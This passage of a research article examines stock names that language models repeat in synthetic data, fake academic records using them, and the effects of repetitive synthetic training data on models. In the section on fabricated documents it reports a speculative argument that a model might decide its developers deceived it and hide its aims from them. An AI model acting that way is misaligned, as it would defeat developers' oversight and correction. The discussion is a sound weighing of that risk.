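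The paper doesn't establish who uploaded the records or why. One possible motive is to raise the citation counts of the real papers the records cite. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a separate group of preprints under nonexistent authors that seem to have had this purpose. *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation* (2025) examines similar behaviour on ResearchGate, a networking site for academics, where suspect profiles had ten papers each and a changing set of obscure first authors.

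Maiberg's report contains no comment from Zenodo, which doesn't seem to have published a reply to the study. Zenodo's general rules would exclude the records. The support page *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* lists fake journals, bulk uploads by publishers and AI-generated work without a verifiable basis in research. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* also forbids presenting invented results as real.

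Enforcing such rules is harder. Zenodo uses automatic classification and human moderators to find spam, but according to *How does Zenodo deal with spam?* the moderators aren't subject experts and can't judge scientific quality. The problem was known before the study, since CERN (2025) lists a September 2025 conference session on spam and AI-generated content in Zenodo. Searching again for the two journal titles would show how many of the 1,655 records are still there.

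### ResearchGate and the control surnames

On ResearchGate, Brzozowski and Chung found 436 publication records with default names. One profile, which ResearchGate had verified through a university email address, lists 35 papers on subjects as different as software security, oil refining and farming, none of which has any citations. At least three list Elena Vasquez as a co-author, and one paper lists both her and Aris Thorne, which would combine default names from Claude and Gemini.

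To see whether such records were becoming more common, Brzozowski and Chung counted ResearchGate pages by month for six surnames: Vasquez, Chen, Okafor, Thorne, Petrova and Voss. They compared these with six control surnames of similar origin, such as Ramirez for Vasquez and Weber for Voss. The monthly count for the default surnames rose sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026, while the count for the control surnames stayed between 2 and 11.

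The two searches weren't equally thorough, however. The search for default names used 36 queries with up to 30 results each, for a maximum of 1,080. The control search used 15 queries with up to ten results each, for a maximum of 150 from 2024 to 2026. The control search's lower limit alone could account for much of the difference between 62 and 11. It doesn't explain why the default surnames increased so suddenly and the controls didn't, so there probably was an increase, but its size is uncertain. Also, only 239 of the 436 records had dates.

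A control search with the same number of queries and results would be easy to run. It could include names that resemble the defaults more closely, because Ramirez and Weber differ from Vasquez and Voss in how common they are among researchers.

Brzozowski and Chung also propose that the dates on these papers indicate when people were using a particular model, but their own results are evidence against this. All six surnames became more common in the same month, although the models that tend to produce them came out at different times. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that this rules out model releases as the immediate cause of the rise, and suggest that the people producing fake papers began to use several models at about the same time.

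Two papers on the 35-paper profile name Elena Vasquez and are dated October 2024, seven months before Claude Sonnet 4 was released. Brzozowski and Chung treat ResearchGate's dates as upload dates, which users can't change. If that is correct, an earlier model or a person chose the name; otherwise, the dates can't establish when anyone used a model.

There seems to be no published replication of the prompt tests or the searches. Voss's lists independently confirm that Claude favours some of the same names, but they cover only one version and come from different requests.

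### The route back into training data

Developers usually begin a pretraining corpus with a crawl, a copy of billions of web pages that a program collects by following links. Other software extracts the text, removes spam and near-duplicates, and keeps the pages that score well for quality. A fluent biography of Elena Vasquez, an invented volcanologist, could easily pass these steps, since most quality filters assess the writing and don't check whether the person exists. The next model would then learn from text that presents her as an expert, and might use her name more often.

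Academic records can enter a corpus when a crawler collects their Zenodo pages or PDFs, or when a developer downloads the titles, authors and abstracts that DataCite makes available to other services. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar, a large database of research papers, had indexed none of the 1,655 Zenodo records, although it listed two papers by Elara Voss from other sources.

Zenodo partly closes one of these routes. It keeps search engines from indexing uploads by users it hasn't yet approved, according to *How does Zenodo deal with spam?*. In October 2026, for example, Zenodo used a tag to ask search engines not to list its page for a statement by AIAL (2026), a research group in Dublin, or follow the page's links. Crawlers that collect training data may ignore the tag, and it doesn't affect the details that DataCite distributes.

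Nobody has shown that these pages have entered a model's training data and made a default name more common. Brzozowski told Maiberg that content with the names is already feeding back into models that scrape the web, but the article gives no measurement to support this. Claude's use of Elena Vasquez fell while the number of pages with her name grew, the opposite of what feedback would produce. This isn't strong evidence against feedback, because developers probably collected much of the data for those versions before most of the pages existed.

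The pages found so far are also few compared with a pretraining corpus. If all 1,655 Zenodo records were added to a corpus the size of OLMo 3's, they would make up one document in 2.4 million. By comparison, Rodriguez appears in more than half of the synthetic documents about Relyvrio. A few thousand pages could still matter if little else in the corpus described fictional experts, but no experiment has tested how many pages would be enough.

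A name can also pass between models without going through the web. Developers train new models directly on older models' answers, as the Allen Institute did with DeepSeek R1, so a default name shared by two models doesn't show that either learned it from a scraped page.

Elara Voss would be the best name for tracing the web route. Since Read found no use of it before 2023, almost any document that contains it must come from a language model or from someone who copied one. Researchers could search dated web crawls and open pretraining corpora for the full name, before and after filtering, to see how much of this text survives into the training data. To find out whether these documents change a model's choice of names, they would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the documents and one without.

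## What repetitive synthetic data does to the models trained on it

Models trained on documents about Dr. Elena Rodriguez often write about her, but that alone doesn't tell us whether the repetition makes them worse. It could do harm in four ways:

- The corpus may contain fewer distinct examples than its document count suggests, so the model learns less from it.
- The model may learn incidental details, such as names and stock phrases, along with the intended content.
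- The model may come to associate a particular name with expertise.
- A capable model may recognise the documents as fabricated and stop trusting them, or stop trusting its developers.

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of a repeated name. Doing so would require training one model on a corpus in which half the documents name Rodriguez, and another on a version in which every document names a different expert. Slocum and colleagues came close when they had Claude replace or remove the fictional people in finished corpora, which hardly changed how far the models accepted a false fact. But a name could affect other things besides acceptance of the fact, and Claude may have repeated its replacement names too.

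Most of the available experiments vary the subjects, structure or source of the documents rather than the names in them. We can't simply apply their results to names, because names make up so little of a text. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried several ways of making 20 generators vary their characters' names, and measured the effect on Distinct-2, the share of a text's two-word sequences that are distinct. No method changed the average score by more than 0.008. On a measure like this, a corpus with one fictional expert could look about as diverse as a corpus with thousands.

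### Fewer distinct examples

A model can still learn different things from documents that share only an expert's name. It learns less if the documents also repeat the same arguments and events.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, tested this kind of repetition with GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite some of the problems to make seven sets of roughly 7,000 problems each. The least varied set came from 7 original problems with 999 rewrites each, and the most varied from about 740 with 9 rewrites each, so the number of distinct problems changed a hundredfold while the size of the sets stayed nearly constant. The researchers then finetuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on each set.

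To score a set's diversity, they measured the distances between numerical representations of its texts and those of a reference set, which contained one rewrite of every GSM8K problem. For sets of equal size, the score is

$$D = e^{-(m-n)/\kappa}$$

where $n$ is the average distance from a synthetic problem to the nearest reference problem, $m$ is the average distance when every synthetic problem must have its own partner in the reference set, and $\kappa$ is the average distance between two reference problems drawn at random.

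In a simple example, four reference problems are all 1 unit apart. Two random draws, which may pick the same problem twice, are 0.75 apart on average, so $\kappa$ is 0.75. If the synthetic set is four copies of the first problem, each copy exactly matches a reference problem, so $n$ is 0. But when the copies are paired one-to-one with the reference problems, three of them are 1 unit from their partners, so $m$ is 0.75 and the score is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. A set with one copy of each problem would score 1.

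Across the seven sets, the diversity score correlated at 0.97 with the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K's test problems. Rewriting did no damage in itself. The model trained on one rewrite of every problem did better than one trained on the original problems, although GPT-5.2's new solutions may have helped.

GPT-4.1 was prompted to be creative with names and contexts. In one of the prompt's examples, Natalia selling clips to her friends becomes Ryan selling packs of gum. These sets were therefore meant to combine new people with the same arithmetic, whereas the Rodriguez corpora keep the same person across many kinds of documents. New names evidently didn't make 7 problems as useful for training as 7,000. The experiment did not test what happens when only the name repeats, though it is hard to see why a model would learn less arithmetic if every problem were about Natalia.

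In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024), Chen, Waheed and colleagues had found a similar pattern in pretraining. They trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 34 billion tokens of ordinary text and code, mixed with synthetic textbook passages. The passages covered 100,000 or 300,000 topics, with 10, 20 or 30 passages per topic. To score diversity, they repeatedly had a language model sort 10 passages into groups, then divided the number of groups by the number of passages per group. Ten similar passages would score 0.1, five pairs 2.5, and ten unrelated passages 10.

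More topics raised both the score and the models' accuracy on standard tests. More passages per topic helped at first, but then the gains stopped or reversed. Some of the benefit of extra topics may come from less repetition in training. Chen and colleagues gave each synthetic set the same weight, equivalent to 4.5 billion tokens, but the sets ranged from 0.58 billion to 4.43 billion tokens, so a model trained on the smallest set about eight times and the largest about once. Repetition can't explain why accuracy stopped rising with more passages per topic, since the larger sets were repeated less.

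Variety doesn't predict performance on every task. *SYNQUE* (Chen and Zhong, 2025) tests ways to pick good synthetic datasets without training on them first. One method picks the datasets whose examples are most spread out. For judging the sentiment of financial tweets, the three datasets it picked averaged 54.2, compared with 49.6 for all 32. For image classification, its picks did worse than average (54.7 against 56.9), and for navigating websites they made no real difference. A dataset can be spread out because it covers more of the task or because it contains more mistakes.

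### More than one generator

Using several generators is another way to vary a corpus. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, started with about 15,000 questions that people had answered and collected new answers either from a Llama model alone or from four models by different developers. They then finetuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version.

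Their main measure was perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of $k$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama assigned its own answers an average perplexity of 1.30. After finetuning on Llama's answers, the new model's output had a perplexity of 1.26, making it more predictable to the original model. Finetuning on four models' answers raised the perplexity to 1.38, and finetuning on people's answers raised it to 2.68.

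Training on data from several sources reduced the narrowing, but the result was still much closer to ordinary Llama output than to the output of a model trained on human answers. The comparison also changes both the number of sources and where the data came from. The single-source model learned from its own family's output, while most of the multi-source model's data came from outside that family. Training on data from a single outside generator, such as Qwen, would show whether the number of sources matters in itself.

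### Rewritten and invented text

A model that rewrites a document takes the people and events from the original, so it has less room to repeat itself than a model that invents one. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of text across more than 1,000 models. With a large training budget, models trained on one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbook chapters that a model wrote from keywords were less useful. Models trained on one-third textbook chapters eventually did better than those trained on ordinary pages alone, but models trained on two-thirds did worse, and models trained only on textbook chapters did notably worse.

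We would expect this if invention led to harmful repetition, but Kang and colleagues didn't count repeated names or examples. Textbooks also differ from the test documents in style and vocabulary, which could produce the same result.

A model can still do well without ordinary web text. The French company PleIAs generated a training corpus from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained only on this corpus scored 11 to 17 points higher than identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs. The developers had first tried rotating the instructions to a single large model, but its questions collapsed into a narrow range of phrasings and formats, so they forced the requests to differ. They didn't train a model on the narrower questions, so we don't know how much of the advantage came from the added variety.

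Repetition can also make a model look better than it is. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe a Stanford attempt to train a model to reply to Reddit posts as real users would. The reinforcement learning rewarded replies close in meaning to an example reply. The reward rose steadily when the model trained on about 10,000 synthetic examples, but barely moved with a similar number of real ones. When a post asked whether politics on social media was ruining people's lives, the synthetic replies agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons, while real users also mocked the poster or analysed how Reddit works.

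A model can earn a high reward on such replies by learning the typical one. Wu and Khatua infer that the improvement wouldn't carry over to real users, but they don't report testing this on the model trained on synthetic replies. Training on real replies hardly worked either, so the experiment mainly shows that the synthetic replies were easier to imitate. Rodriguez could mislead developers in the same way, because a model that learns to expect her name gets better at predicting Relyvrio documents without learning anything more about the drug.

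### Successive models

The best-known warning about synthetic data concerns model collapse, in which variety disappears over a succession of models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) finetuned a small Meta model on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages from that text, and finetuned the next model on the continuations. When they repeated this with none of the original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

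In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that developers don't normally throw away old data. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short stories, then trained new models on the output of earlier ones. Prediction error rose when each new batch of stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added each batch to the existing stories.

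They also worked out the error for a simple linear model. The table gives it as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data for each new model | Error after $n$ models | Error after 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | $n$ | 10 |
| Latest synthetic data only, but more each time | $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$ | 2.9 |
| Original data and all synthetic data so far | at most $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$ | 1.5 |

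The last sum never exceeds 1.65, however many models follow. The other two grow without limit.

Later theory is less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that synthetic data generally keeps harming models trained on a mixture with real data unless its share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding because the paper holds the total amount of data fixed and measures whether replacing some real data with synthetic data increases the error, whereas they asked whether the error keeps growing. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) challenges their finding more directly. It shows that keeping the old data prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse anyway.

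Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in the literature, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare kinds of data. They conclude that developers can easily avoid the catastrophic versions but should take the loss of rare data seriously. Schaeffer also worked on the reply to Shumailov and colleagues, so *Position* is not an independent assessment of that reply.

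None of these experiments tested a repeated persona. Rodriguez was already common in the output of the first generator, before any model had trained on another's text. Model collapse, in its simplest form, starts with sampling error, the chance differences between one batch of text and the next. Suppose each new model reproduced the name frequencies in its training data perfectly and wrote 40,000 documents, starting with Rodriguez in 56% of them. Her share would typically change by about a quarter of a percentage point per round, and she would take roughly 55,000 rounds on average to appear in every document or in none. Sampling error therefore explains almost none of her frequency. Preference training could change it much faster, but the researchers didn't measure that.

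The repetition would barely change a model's average prediction error. If a model reserved 56% of its probability for Rodriguez when naming an expert, every other expert's name would have only 44% of its former probability. In a 500-token document that names one other expert, this would raise perplexity from 20 to about 20.03.

The stories Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as their original data were also synthetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them for the TinyStories dataset, which was highly repetitive from the start. A model that reproduces that repetition does well on test stories from the same source.

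### Incidental details

TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories for training very small models, is good evidence that models learn such habits. *TinyStories* (2023) reports that the generated stories were very repetitive even at a high temperature, so every story was required to include three random words. This widened the vocabulary, but *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) reports that 59% of the stories still contained "once upon a time".

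Finke and colleagues generated a more varied replacement, SimpleStories, which has about 2 million stories in English. Its most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of them. Names still recur, with "a girl named Mia" appearing in 3.0% of the stories, or about 60,000, and "a boy named Leo" in 2.7%.

The equivalent list of four-word phrases for TinyStories contains no names, but this doesn't mean its names were more varied. Its usual formula, "a little girl named", is already four words long without the name. Counting five-word phrases, or the names themselves, would allow a fair comparison.

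Finke and colleagues trained a small single-layer model on each collection and examined the links in its weights between one token and the next to see what it had learned. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link ran from the start of a text to the word "once". Between 6 and 10% of the unusually strong links involved stray characters left by encoding errors in the dataset. The SimpleStories model relied less on common word pairs.

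It is harder to tell whether the added variety produced better stories. A language model gave higher grades to stories by the SimpleStories models, but those models also used a different architecture and a new tokenizer. The new tokenizer alone raised the coherence grade by 26.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Rodriguez appears in the output of all 20 models trained on the five corpora, which fits the same pattern, although nobody has ruled out that the base models already favoured her name. The few lighthouse stories in OLMo's post-training data may have had a similar influence, but that link is also unproven.

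An unwanted name takes up very little of a model's capacity. *It's All Training* cites an estimate that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 3.6 billion bits for a model with 1 billion parameters. "Elena Rodriguez" takes 120 bits as plain text. Repeating one name even saves capacity, since thousands of different names would need more room. The harm is to users who want a varied cast and get the same doctor again.

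### A name that suggests expertise

A model that has read thousands of documents in which Elena Rodriguez chairs committees and writes guidelines might treat her name as a sign of authority. It could then give too much weight to a false claim attributed to her, or assume that a real person called Elena Rodriguez is a scientist.

No experiment seems to have tested whether a repeated persona's name gains authority with a model trained on the data. A model can connect one name with many kinds of expertise, as one of the baking models did with Rodriguez, but that doesn't show that it treats her claims as true. Slocum and colleagues' replacements had a small effect, which gives some reason to doubt that her name would carry much authority. But that result concerns how a model learns a claim during training, and the name could still affect how the model judges later claims.

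Researchers could test whether the documents teach a model to trust Rodriguez by asking it to rate unfamiliar claims, with each claim attributed to Rodriguez in one version and to an equally plausible name that isn't in the documents in another. If the model trusted Rodriguez more after finetuning and the base model didn't, the documents would have caused the difference.

### Documents that a model can recognise as fabricated

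Some developers now use synthetic documents to influence a model's character. For example, researchers at Geodesic have added documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining data, hoping that a model will identify with the examples. One objection is that this could backfire with a sufficiently capable model.

The documents are unusual, the argument goes, because a language model wrote them and nothing else in the training data refers to the people and events they describe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some evidence that a pretrained model can learn to judge a document's quality and adjust how much it learns from that document. A model might therefore represent the fabricated documents differently from real ones. When post-training later gives it a more definite character, it could conclude from that difference that its developers had tried to deceive it. It might then adopt a role from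 fiction, such as the hero of *The Matrix* who rebels against the makers of a false world, and hide its aims from its developers.

Defenders of the method reply that no experiment has shown this, and that a model trained without the synthetic documents seems more likely to resent its later training. Developers could also tell the model openly that the stories are synthetic, which would remove the deception and might not make the stories less effective. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the reliability of a document's supposed source made little difference to what the models learned. But those experiments used about 20 million tokens per false fact, compared with about 11 billion in the pretraining work. False facts that contradicted basic knowledge also looked different inside the model.

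The two sides also disagree about timing. The model would have to understand its own situation while reading the documents, or remember them in detail once it understood. Defenders think the first is unlikely, and that by the time the second was possible, the model would have seen so much synthetic text that it had no reason to single out these documents. The reply is that the model might not need to remember them if pretraining had already taught it to represent real and fabricated text differently. It might also object more to invented accounts of the world than to synthetic maths exercises. The argument's own proponent considers the evidence weak.

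Experiments support the premise that synthetic text is distinctive. Schaffelder and Gatt found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave its own answers a median perplexity of 1.3, other models' answers 2.6 and human answers 7.0. Wu and Khatua likewise found that Qwen3-8B could predict GPT-4o-mini's replies about as easily as its own, while real users' replies were much less predictable. But an accurate synthetic textbook would also be predictable, so a model would need more than predictability to tell it from a fabrication.

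A repeated persona could be a clue that the documents are false. A reader who finds Rodriguez in several unrelated professions has good reason to suspect fabrication, as the large model that read the CDD samples sometimes did. But that model was looking for clues about the training data, which a model in training isn't asked to do. Slocum and colleagues' marker also gave their models an easy way to tell synthetic documents from web pages, and the models usually accepted the false facts anyway. The marker didn't indicate that the documents were false. Giving the experts different names would remove one clue that they are, but the text around the names would be as predictable as before.

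## Supplying names and personas from outside the generator

The most direct way to stop a generator from repeating a name is to choose the name before the generator writes anything. A program draws a name at random from a list, puts it in the request and asks for a document about that person. The generator's own preference for Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen then has no influence on the choice. (The alternative is to leave the choice with the generator but tell it to vary its names or avoid certain ones, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues did.)

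Even a short list of names greatly reduces repetition. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources language models prefer when facts conflict, creates fictional people by combining the 200 most frequent US first names with the 200 most frequent surnames, which gives up to 40,000 full names. If a developer drew evenly from these for a corpus of 40,000 documents, each name would appear once on average, and the most repeated name would appear seven or eight times. In a corpus of the same size about Relyvrio, Elena Rodriguez would appear in about 22,400 documents. Each first name on the list would still appear in about 200 documents.

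*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a free NVIDIA program in which the developer defines a dataset as a set of columns. The program samples some columns from a statistical distribution the developer specifies. It fills others with text from a language model, whose prompt can refer to values in other columns. The program determines which columns depend on which, so it draws a person's name and age before it requests the biography. The developer can inspect a small preview before the full run.

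A supplied name replaces the default for only one person. In the Roman concrete corpus, the generator often added Rodriguez even though the request named Dr. Marina Castelletti. To prevent this, a developer would have to supply a name for everyone a document might mention, without knowing how many people that will be. The developer could include several spare names in each request.

Some names also have to stay the same across documents. Castelletti discovers the self-repairing concrete, and the corpus would contradict itself if each document credited a different person. Random names therefore suit only incidental people whom the key facts don't mention, such as a committee chair or a cookery teacher.

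### The FAME comparison

*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) compared supplied names with freely invented ones. The researchers needed fictional people to test machine unlearning, which removes particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A model can't have been trained on facts about someone who doesn't exist, so the researchers can control exactly which facts are added and then removed. FAME contains 1,000 biographies of actors and film directors, 200 each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

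For each biography, a program chose the details first. The name came from Faker, a software library that generates names typical of a given language, and the birthplace and hobbies came from prepared lists. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a text of 200 to 350 words that had to include 20 facts about the person. An automatic check compared the text with the chosen details.

The researchers also let Gemini choose everything for 50 people in each language. They compared these with 50 people picked at random from the finished biographies, using three measures. Uniqueness is the number of distinct names divided by the total number of names. Embedding diversity also catches names that are merely similar. It converts each name into a list of numbers, treats two names as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above 0.85, and reports the share that remains. Entropy measures how evenly the names are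 spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people with name $i$. If everyone has the same name, the entropy is 0. If all 50 names differ, it is $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6, the highest possible value.

In the table, the number before each arrow is for names that Gemini chose, and the number after it is for supplied names.

| Language | Uniqueness (%) | Embedding diversity (%) | Entropy |
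|---|---|---|---|
| German | 42 → 100 | 26 → 100 | 3.6 → 5.6 |
| Italian | 46 → 100 | 34 → 100 | 3.8 → 5.6 |
| English | 60 → 100 | 52 → 98 | 4.3 → 5.6 |
| French | 62 → 100 | 28 → 98 | 4.5 → 5.6 |
| Spanish | 82 → 100 | 64 → 100 | 5.3 → 5.6 |

When no names were supplied, Gemini gave the 50 German speakers only 21 different names. Their entropy was 3.6, about the same as for 12 equally common names. In French it used 31 different names, but only 14 remained after the measure merged similar ones, so many were probably variations on a few.

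The scores for supplied names show little more than that Gemini used the names it received. Fifty draws from a list of 5,000 names would contain no repeats about 78% of the time, so a sample this small can't distinguish such a list from one of 5 million. The difference wouldn't matter for most purposes, since each of 5,000 names would appear in only about eight of 40,000 documents.

The free choices are more surprising, because Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers to Brzozowski and Chung. Its 50 English-speaking film people had 30 different names, so no name can have appeared more than 21 times. The model therefore repeated itself much less when inventing actors and directors for FAME than when inventing experts, although the wording of the requests also differed.

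For birthplaces, the lists sometimes reduced variety. In English, uniqueness fell from 56% to 48%. In Spanish, it stayed at 42%, but embedding diversity fell from 34% to 20%. Gemini had generated birthplaces from across the English- and Spanish-speaking worlds, whereas Savelli and colleagues deliberately limited the lists to one country per language, the United Kingdom for English and Spain for Spanish.

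### Personas without names

Many developers supply a description of a person instead of a name. In persona seeding, each request includes a different description, such as "a computer scientist", and asks the model to write from that person's perspective. Ge, Chan and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent built Persona Hub, a large collection of such descriptions, which they presented in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024).

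The researchers started with a large collection of web text and asked a language model who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each page. Given a page from a mathematics textbook, for instance, the model produces a specialised description of someone who works in that field. This method rarely produces people who are less visible on the web, such as children, so the researchers also asked the model who had a close relationship with each person it had described. Given a nurse at a children's hospital, the model might describe a child who is a patient there. They repeated this step six times, then removed descriptions nearly identical in wording or meaning, which left 1,015,863,523 personas.

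To test the collection, Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1.09 million maths problems, each based on a different persona. They finetuned Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on 1.07 million of these, and it scored 64.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 49.6%. The problems were clearly useful, but this comparison can't show how much the personas contributed, because the two models were finetuned on different data.

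Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether personas make text more varied. They first compared two sets of instructions generated from personas with two sets written by people. One measure was the compression ratio, which is the size of a text divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a higher ratio means less variety. The human sets scored 2.47 and 2.58, and the persona sets scored 2.84 and 3.20. The persona sets were also less varied on the four other measures.

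The researchers then tested whether detailed descriptions work better than short ones. They took 100 creative-writing requests and 100 personas from Persona Hub, and made a short version of each persona by keeping only its first clause. For example, a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers became "a PR manager". They collected answers to each request with the detailed personas, the short personas and no persona, then repeated the test with a limit on answer length. The table gives the compression ratios for these answers. The ratio for the human answers was 2.51.

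| Model | Length limit | No persona | Short persona | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 |

Personas made the wording slightly more varied, and detailed personas did barely more than short ones. For Llama, limiting the length had a larger effect than adding a persona, though this may be partly because diversity scores tend to depend on text length. With both models, the answers to different requests were about as similar in meaning with personas as without them.

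Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas increase variety only in larger models. Personas lowered a measure of long phrases repeated across answers from 0.86 to 0.59 in DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, but raised it from 1.89 to 2.50 in Llama, which has 70 billion. The two models come from different developers and were trained differently, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

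Longer requests also made the answers generated with detailed and short personas more alike, apparently because a detailed instruction affects the answer more than the description of the person does. That is a problem for synthetic document finetuning, where every request is supposed to include several paragraphs of universe context.

### Why the default name remains

Personas can make a text more varied without affecting its names, and none of these measures counts names. The descriptions in Persona Hub typically give a job and some interests, which leaves the generator to name the person. If $w_k$ is the share of requests that use description $k$, a name's share of the whole corpus is

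$$P(\text{name}) = \sum_k w_k\,P(\text{name} \mid k)$$

Varying the descriptions makes a name less common only if different descriptions lead to different names, which they sometimes do. Voss got "Marcus Chen" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 every time he asked for a software developer, and "Kira Voss" 31 times out of 100 when he asked for a spaceship pilot. In a corpus with equal numbers of developers and pilots, Chen's share would fall to 50%. But every software developer would still be named Marcus Chen, and even if developers made up only 1% of a corpus of 40,000 documents, the name would appear in 400.

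In other cases, the name stays the same when the description changes. Brzozowski and Chung's 30 prompts asked for several kinds of expert, and Claude Sonnet 4 still used the name Elena Vasquez in 67% of its answers. Adding an age or a home town might help more than adding a job, because it makes some names implausible. But this isn't reliable, since all 100 of Voss's women from York were named Eleanor.

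The persona may not be a character in the text. Given a request for a maths problem that a nurse might write, the generator could write one about a patient, and would then have to choose the patient's name.

### Supplying half a name

Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave the generator a first name but not a surname when they built *Privasis*, a collection of 1.4 million fictional documents, such as therapy notes and bank records, that contain private information. They used the collection to train models that remove such information from a text.

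A program draws each first name from US Social Security records, and a language model fills in the surname, ethnicity, citizenship and other details. The model then lists kinds of document that could mention this person, and the program picks one at random. The program chooses the background situation and the document's format the same way, from lists the model writes. This probably gives more variety than asking for a single kind of document each time, because a model that has just written "medical record" in a list is unlikely to write it again on the next line.

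The model writes the document and revises it up to three times. A revision replaces the previous draft only if it scores well enough on a combination of quality and variety. Kim and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which rises as the documents differ more in meaning. A score of 10 means the documents are as varied as 10 completely different ones.

They tested parts of this process by removing them one at a time and generating 500 documents.

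| Version | Vendi score | Diversity of two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Full process | 57.3 | 0.890 |
| No revision | 53.2 | 0.885 |
| Revision without the variety score | 50.1 | 0.863 |
| No chosen document type or format | 39.4 | 0.905 |

Removing the document type and format reduced the Vendi score by almost a third. Two-word sequences became slightly more diverse, so a check based only on vocabulary would have missed the loss.

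This result is weak evidence for outside lists, because the document types and formats came from a language model. It shows that variety depends on making these choices before writing. Kim and colleagues kept the supplied first names in every version, so the test doesn't measure the names' effect. Counting the surnames would show whether the generator still reused the same few when given the first name.

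### Names from population statistics

Developers can also take names from official statistics. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how the company does this for a collection of invented people from seven countries. A statistical model of the population first supplies each person's age, sex, education, occupation and location. It is meant to prevent implausible combinations, such as a three-year-old surgeon. A language model then receives these details with the person's full name and writes about their background and interests. It must include the name in every description.

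NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) reports 970,000 different full names, which may include middle names, built from 53,700 first names and 118,000 surnames. Its 6 million personas are probably six descriptions each of 1 million people, as in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan*. If so, no full name can belong to more than about 30,000 people, or 3% of them, and the real maximum is probably far lower. The Japanese version has about 950,000 names for 1 million people.

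The Korean version has only 209,000 names for 1 million people, with 118 surnames, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*. This repetition isn't necessarily mode collapse, because a few surnames are very common in Korea and a realistic set of names should repeat about as often as names do in the population.

*Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) compares the Korean personas with official statistics. The table gives Cramér's V, which measures how strongly attributes are related, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). For names and military service, Bae estimated the official value from published rates because no full table was available.

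| Attributes | Nemotron personas | Official statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Name, birth year and sex | 0.205 | 0.183 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 |
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 |
| University subject and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 |
| Military service, age and sex | 0.080 | 0.224 |

The names pass this check. Older people tend to have older names, as they do in the Korean Supreme Court's records, which NVIDIA used as a source. The occupations are less realistic. Women's share of male-dominated occupations is two to three times as high as in the official figures, although the size of the gap depends partly on how one classifies the job titles. The likely reason, given in NVIDIA's documentation, is that sex, education and university subject affect a person's occupation independently in the dataset.

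Names are easier to supply than most attributes because a believable name mainly has to suit a person's sex, age and origin, and official records often cover sex and age. A believable occupation, for example, depends on many more things.

NVIDIA uses these personas in training its Nemotron models. For example, it joins whole records into long documents and gives a persona to a model that plays the user in practice conversations. According to NVIDIA, 10,000 customer queries generated without personas would come from variations on the same few people. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether models trained with the personas invent characters with more varied names.

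### Biased lists and unsuitable names

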